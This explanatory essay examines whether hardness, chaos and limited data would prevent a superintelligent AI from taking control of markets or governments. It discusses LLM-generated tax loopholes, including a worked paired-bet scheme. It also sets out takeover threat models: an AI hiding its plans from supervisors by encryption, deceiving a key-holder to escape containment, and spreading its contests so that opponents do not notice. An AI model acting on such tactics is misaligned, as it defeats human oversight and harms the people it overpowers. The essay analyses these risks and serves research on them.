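A bank that knows which assets are lemons can hide them easily, without solving a hard problem. Hardness therefore helps the side with private information, whether or not that side is more intelligent. An ordinary bank could cheat a superintelligent buyer who had only the contracts to examine. A superintelligent bank could cheat everyone else in the same way, and would probably also know more about its mortgages.

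Buyers can protect themselves without finding the dense group. They can insist that the bank assign mortgages to derivatives by public lottery, and then check that it did. They can make the bank keep a randomly chosen share of the derivatives, or refuse to buy anything so complicated. In this example they could also sue, since the 50 bad derivatives would stand out once the lemons had defaulted.

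### Changing the rules

Models of elections and markets hold the rules fixed and assume that everyone has to play, so they leave out most of the defences that real institutions have. Institutions can change their rules, delay decisions, audit people and refuse to deal with them. Election organisers, for instance, could add a preliminary round that pairs off the candidates, and draw the pairs only after people have voted. Conitzer and Walsh note that this can make manipulation harder than NP-complete problems. Manipulators would also have to vote without knowing the pairs, so even with unlimited computing power they would be gambling on the draw.

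But institutions with long rulebooks may have loopholes, and AI can search for them. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, collected 36 known strategies for avoiding American taxes. For each strategy, they gave two language models from 2024 the relevant laws, the taxpayer's circumstances and the strategy's goal, and asked for a complete plan. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 plans from OpenAI's o1-preview would fully work, and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

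One of o1-preview's plans appears to be new. It uses a shared investment fund and a pair of opposite bets, where one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and each bet gains or loses $1 million. The fund closes the losing bet, which gives the taxpayer a $900,000 loss for tax purposes. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same year, the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer reports a gain of only $100,000. The taxpayer can deduct a net loss of $800,000, although the two bets together lost nothing. Congress had restricted such paired bets, but the plan avoids the restriction because the fund closes both in the same tax year.

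The models were much worse at recognising plans that fail. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known strategy so that it couldn't work, OpenAI's o3 called 12 of the 36 altered strategies legally arguable, and Claude 4 Sonnet called 20. Another study, *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), found that GPT-4o detected an inconsistency in the tax code with only one of three ways of asking. Reliable detection required translating the law into formal rules and checking them with a separate logic program. All these models are now well behind the best available, so the results show what was possible in 2024 and 2025 rather than the limit of what models can do.

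Governments can use the same methods. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that simulates what taxpayers could do under a formal version of the law, and suggests publicly testing every new law this way. The main obstacle was that language models couldn't yet translate laws into formal rules well enough. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 of their strategies with researchers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, but published only five.

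Most of the 36 came from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions, so the agency had already identified them. Identifying them takes time, and a taxpayer needs only one loophole that works this year. Many taxpayers don't need a plan that would win in court. They can try one that is arguable enough to avoid penalties and hope that nobody audits them. An AI that produced hundreds of arguable plans at once could overwhelm an agency that examines them one by one, unless the agency had similar tools and enough auditors.

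American courts can disallow a transaction that has no real purpose apart from saving tax, even if it follows every written rule. Gaps are harder to find in a vague standard like this than in a precise rule, because nobody knows exactly what the standard covers until a judge decides, but this also leaves honest taxpayers uncertain.

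## Do hardness and unpredictability prevent large-scale outmanoeuvring?

Winning control of a market or a government takes years and involves thousands of people who can resist. An agent that excels at single games or negotiations might still fail to win that control. Several writers argue that even a superintelligence would fail at this scale because of computational hardness, chaos, missing data or a lack of resources. Critics reply that these obstacles limit everyone, so the winner only has to cope with them better than its opponents do.

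### Does hardness bind both sides equally?

Adams expects hard problems to box in AI systems just as they box in people.

Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Scott Aaronson's answer to the argument from computational hardness. He argues that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as much as computers, so it doesn't distinguish between them. To defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than ours, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

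Limits that apply equally to both sides can still leave a large gap between them. Suppose that planning one step further ahead doubles the work, because each step offers two options. One planner can compare about 1,000 plans, which is enough to look 10 steps ahead. A rival with a billion times as much computing power can look 40 steps ahead. Hardness limits the rival's gain to 30 extra steps, but the rival can still plan four times as far ahead.

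Many hard problems can also be solved, or nearly solved, in practice. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard. Yet Branwen notes that programs have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow likewise stresses that practical methods often succeed on NP-complete problems. An agent can also switch to an easier problem, as when a warehouse robot that navigates poorly follows lines painted on the floor.

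Small improvements may also be worth a lot. A shipping company that cut the last 1–2% of waste from its routes would gain a major advantage, because profit margins in the industry are only a few per cent. Branwen adds that humans, whose brains have about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, took over the planet even though each extra neuron probably added less than the one before.

Computational hardness sometimes favours whoever sets the problem. The bank that hid bad mortgages in its derivatives could do so easily, but detecting them was hard for its customers. Similarly, an AI could encrypt its plans, and hardness would then limit the people trying to supervise it.

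### A test from cryptography

Adams suggests using computationally hard problems to build obstacles around AI, as cryptographers use them against eavesdroppers. He wrote in April 2026 that serious people mostly don't expect strong AI to make cryptography useless.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two new attacks that the company's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other targets a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither affected any system in use. As Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can check it by running the code.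 The AES attack is a subtler speed-up that takes more expert attention to check.

These results give some reason to doubt Adams's confidence, though they don't show that strong AI will make cryptography useless. No theorem shows that the encryption people use is hard to break. Its security depends on conjectures about particular problems, and those conjectures can fail even if P ≠ NP. A fast method for NP-complete problems would break nearly all practical cryptography, but an attacker can break one cipher without such a method. AI helped to show that people had misjudged how hard something was, both with HAWK and with the refutation of ETH.

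If an AI broke a widely used cipher, P ≠ NP would be as plausible as before, and users could switch to a stronger cipher. Encrypting a message with a secret list of random digits, as long as the message and used only once, would still hide its contents from any codebreaker, because that protection doesn't depend on hardness. AI can also help defenders test a proposed cipher before anyone relies on it. But switching ciphers doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, and intelligence agencies can store encrypted traffic for years in the hope of reading it later.

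Attackers usually have easier options than solving the mathematical problem that protects a system. According to Branwen, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that America's National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs, tapped private cables, and obtained keys by legal orders or hacking. The difficulty of factoring large numbers is often among the least important influences on a system's security. A box that used hard problems to contain an AI would have the same weakness, because someone has to hold the key, and the AI might persuade or deceive that person.

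### Chaos and the horizon of prediction

Hardness makes some calculations take too long, but chaos can defeat even a predictor that calculates instantly. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts out almost perfect soon becomes worthless. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as the classic example. After about ten days, detailed simulations predict it less accurately than the historical average for the place and season.

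Suppose a forecaster measures the present with an error of $δ$, the error grows as $e^{λt}$, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches $Δ$. The forecast then lasts for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{λ}\ln\frac{Δ}{δ}.$$

If the measurement becomes a million times more accurate, $T$ increases by $\ln(10^6)/λ$, or about $13.8/λ$. When errors double every day, $λ$ is about 0.69 per day, so this adds about 20 days to $T$. A second millionfold improvement adds another 20.

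Heninger (2023) worked out an example with pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Nobody can launch a pinball with an error smaller than an atom, so no intelligence could predict the thirteenth bounce.

One player can have a large advantage over another even when neither can predict far ahead. By the same figures, a player who knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict between three and four bounces. Atomic precision is a million times finer and adds fewer than nine bounces, but that more than triples how far ahead the player can predict.

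It is also unclear how well the model describes people. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but it is not known whether this makes a whole person's behaviour unpredictable. They argue that if it does, even a superintelligence would find it harder to control an individual precisely over the long term. They also point out that chaos often leaves averages predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages also drift unpredictably.

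*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument would also show that humans can't achieve much, since chaos is common and planning needs prediction. To rule out a superintelligent strategist, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity in the world, leaving only chaos. Few people who expect science to keep advancing would accept that.

The record of human forecasters also suggests that not everyone is near the limit of what can be predicted. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants in the same tournament were about events 100 days away. They achieved this longer horizon without exponentially more data or effort. Some spent only a few hours a day on a long list of questions, so they probably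 didn't weigh vastly more factors than everyone else. Even so, forecasts of world politics fall towards chance at three to five years. Superforecasters also showed no ability to foresee shocks such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, though the consequences of a shock may be much easier to predict once it has happened.

Sotala doubts that the point of diminishing returns happens to lie at the human level. The width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals all limit human intelligence, and these limits are unrelated to how much further thought would help. What counts as predictable has also changed before. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory of the atmosphere.

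### Can intelligence make up for missing data?

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) lists four ways a system can get better at prediction: calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions, or getting better data. Accuracy can't improve beyond a perfect calculation, and speed can't exceed what the hardware allows. The system holds its starting assumptions before it sees any evidence, so it has no evidence to improve them with. Data has no such limit, but the system must get it from the outside world. Benthall concludes that an AI couldn't become a vastly better predictor just by rewriting its own code, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

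Suppose a lobbyist wants to know how often a certain minister gives way under pressure. If the minister has been in 25 comparable disputes, even a perfect statistical analysis will leave a typical error of up to 10 percentage points. Getting that down to 1 point would take 2,500 disputes, more than any minister has been in.

A clever lobbyist could, though, learn from other ministers and so start with better assumptions about this one. A reasoner can use what it learned in one field as its starting assumptions in another, although Benthall is right that it can't improve the beliefs it held before it had any evidence. As Sotala notes, a system can also test its model of people against recorded conversations and speeches, without meeting them.

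Better use of the same facts can also help. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. Sotala retells Klein's example of a professor who used only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to forecast, fairly accurately, how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. His main error was expecting the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised. A system that could track thousands of variables might have included the government's caution, but only if there was some evidence of it.

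Benthall says his argument isn't decisive. It concerns a machine that improves itself in isolation, so it doesn't apply to a company whose AI talks to millions of customers.

### Long-term strategy

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, combine an argument from chaos with a claim about where intelligence is useful. A client can judge a bridge design or a piece of software as soon as it is finished, but a ten-year plan for a company can't be judged with confidence until years later, and it depends on many people who are hard to predict. They therefore expect AI to be a superb engineer but to have little or no advantage as a chief executive. Elaborate plans with many branches of moves and countermoves work in chess, but they fail when events keep happening that none of the branches covered.

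As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about the 80th percentile. Doctors averaged 1.2, or about the 88th. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

The same data also contain evidence for the opposite view. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees averaged only 0.4, and those with 25 to 249 employees 0.6. Barak and Edelman count the number of people involved as part of what makes a task long-term, yet the scores rise with firm size. Leaders also need ambition, contacts and luck, so a modest average score doesn't show that more ability would be useless to them. The dispute is also about agents far outside the human range, and none of these men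 was.

Barak and Edelman also argued in 2022 that long-term strategy is hard to train. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of ending in failure, a learner gets through 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time, so it almost never sees a success. But a developer can reward progress along the way. Jacob Hilton and colleagues found in 2023 that the practice a system needs is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the task's length, which is a much lower barrier than exponential growth.

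Their better argument is that an AI with long-term aims would face humans assisted by AI systems working on short tasks as engineers, analysts and security experts. The question is then whether a firm run entirely by AI would beat one with a human chief executive and AI staff.

A human working with an AI might add nothing, as has happened in chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and programs could beat programs playing alone, but programs have since improved so much that a human partner no longer helps. If the same were true in business, a chief executive would do best to accept all the AI's advice. Barak and Edelman reply that business is less predictable than chess, and that an adviser can usually explain how a decision will raise revenue or market share. Checking an explanation takes less skill than finding the plan. Their argument also depends on the AI staff being nearly as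 capable as the rival and staying on the humans' side.

One of their readers objected that they would have to show that every kind of long-term plan fails, because an AI needs only one kind that works.

### Can control replace prediction?

Professional pinball players can't predict a ball's path over 12 bounces, and they don't try. They catch the ball with a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one commenter argued that this defeats the whole example, because good players can keep scoring for a very long time by keeping the ball away from places where its unpredictability matters.

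In the error model, this works because the error grows only between corrections. If a player can measure the ball's position to within $δ$ and correct its course every $τ$ seconds, the error grows to about $δe^{λτ}$ before each correction, however long the game lasts. If someone could nudge the ball after every bounce, an error of a tenth of a millimetre would reach only half a millimetre before the next nudge. Without corrections, it would be as large as a disk after four bounces.

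Fast corrections can therefore make up for poor forecasts. The same commenter gives the example of experimental fusion reactors, which contain an extremely chaotic hot gas. Their control systems aren't very clever, but they react before the gas can get far out of place. In a forum discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter suggests another approach, which is to ask an AI for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. For example, a campaign can hold its rallies indoors so that it doesn't need a weather forecast.

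Control requires a means of influencing the system, though. Meteorologists can forecast a hurricane days ahead but can't steer it. In politics, the people an agent wants to control may also be trying to control the agent, and unlike a physical object, they adjust their behaviour to counter any influence they notice.

When neither opponent can forecast far ahead, the one that reacts faster has an advantage. Suppose the errors in each side's plans double every month. They would grow by less than 20% between revisions for a company that revises its plan every week, but about 4,000-fold for a regulator that revises its rules once a year. An AI that reacts within seconds might be able to manage a situation that neither side could forecast.

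An agent can learn by trial and error over years of lobbying and trade. An open seizure of power depends much more on prediction because it has to work the first time. If it fails, the agent loses the chance to surprise its opponents.

### Contests with no winning line

*Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel in The Intrinsic Perspective, argues that some situations have no winning strategy. An ordinary chess player can beat a superintelligence that has only its king and pawns. In the strategy game StarCraft, Hoel expects that a 30-second head start would be enough for great human players to win consistently. People judge how much intelligence matters from contests in which both sides start equal, which are rare in the real world. A lone AI trying to conquer the world would be like a StarCraft player with a single worker against opponents whose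 bases cover the entire map.

Hoel is right that resources can outweigh skill, but his argument is about an AI that starts with almost nothing. A commenter in the pinball discussion made a similar point about Go, in which even an infinitely intelligent player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Another replied that people who aren't worried about AI are giving it as big a head start as they can. One of Hoel's readers thought it more likely that humanity would hand over control by letting AI make more and more of its decisions. An AI could also gain power through speed, numbers or new technology, without a better strategy.

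How much a starting position matters depends on how an advantage builds up over many contests. Suppose two sides hold 100 units between them and bet one unit at a time until one side has everything. If the stronger side wins each bet with probability $p$ and starts with $k$ units, it ends up with all 100 with probability

$$\frac{1 - r^k}{1 - r^{100}}, \qquad \text{where } r = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

| Starting units | Wins 50% of bets | Wins 51% | Wins 55% | Wins 60% |
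| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 18% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 87% | 98% |
| 50 | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A player with a 55% chance of winning each bet takes everything about 87% of the time if they start with a tenth of the total, but only 18% of the time if they start with a single unit, because one early loss is enough to ruin them. This supports both Branwen's argument that small advantages can accumulate into crushing ones and Hoel's argument that starting resources can decide the outcome.

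The player with one unit has poor odds only because it has to bet everything at once. If it could bet a tenth of a unit each time, its chance of success would rise to 87%. An AI could similarly start with many small trades or freelance jobs, where a loss hardly matters, but it couldn't divide a war into small bets.

Compounding also takes time. The player with ten units needs about 770 bets on average before the series ends, or 64 years at one bet a month. Software that trades online could make that many bets in a day, but a government holds few elections and signs few treaties.

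The model also assumes that the bets are independent. Suppose instead that the stronger side has a single method, which has a 55% chance of working against everybody and otherwise works against nobody. That side then takes everything 55% of the time, whether it starts with one unit or ten. The attackers who beat KataGo repeatedly with the same trick had this kind of advantage, which lasts until somebody finds a defence.

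Real opponents also respond to losing. Suppose the player starts with 10 units and wins 55% of bets until it holds 50. Its opponents then become alarmed, share what they have learned and stop making their usual mistakes, so every later bet is even. The player's chance of taking everything falls from 87% to 43%. If the opponents work together so well that they win 55% of the later bets, the player's chance falls to about 1 in 26,000.

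The losers will find it difficult to unite in time, because each may prefer a separate deal, as the two suppliers did when the company played them off against each other. They also have to notice what is happening. A player with a 55% win rate wins about 11 of every 20 contests, which looks no different from slight luck, and a careful strategist could spread its contests among many opponents so that none of them saw more than a few.
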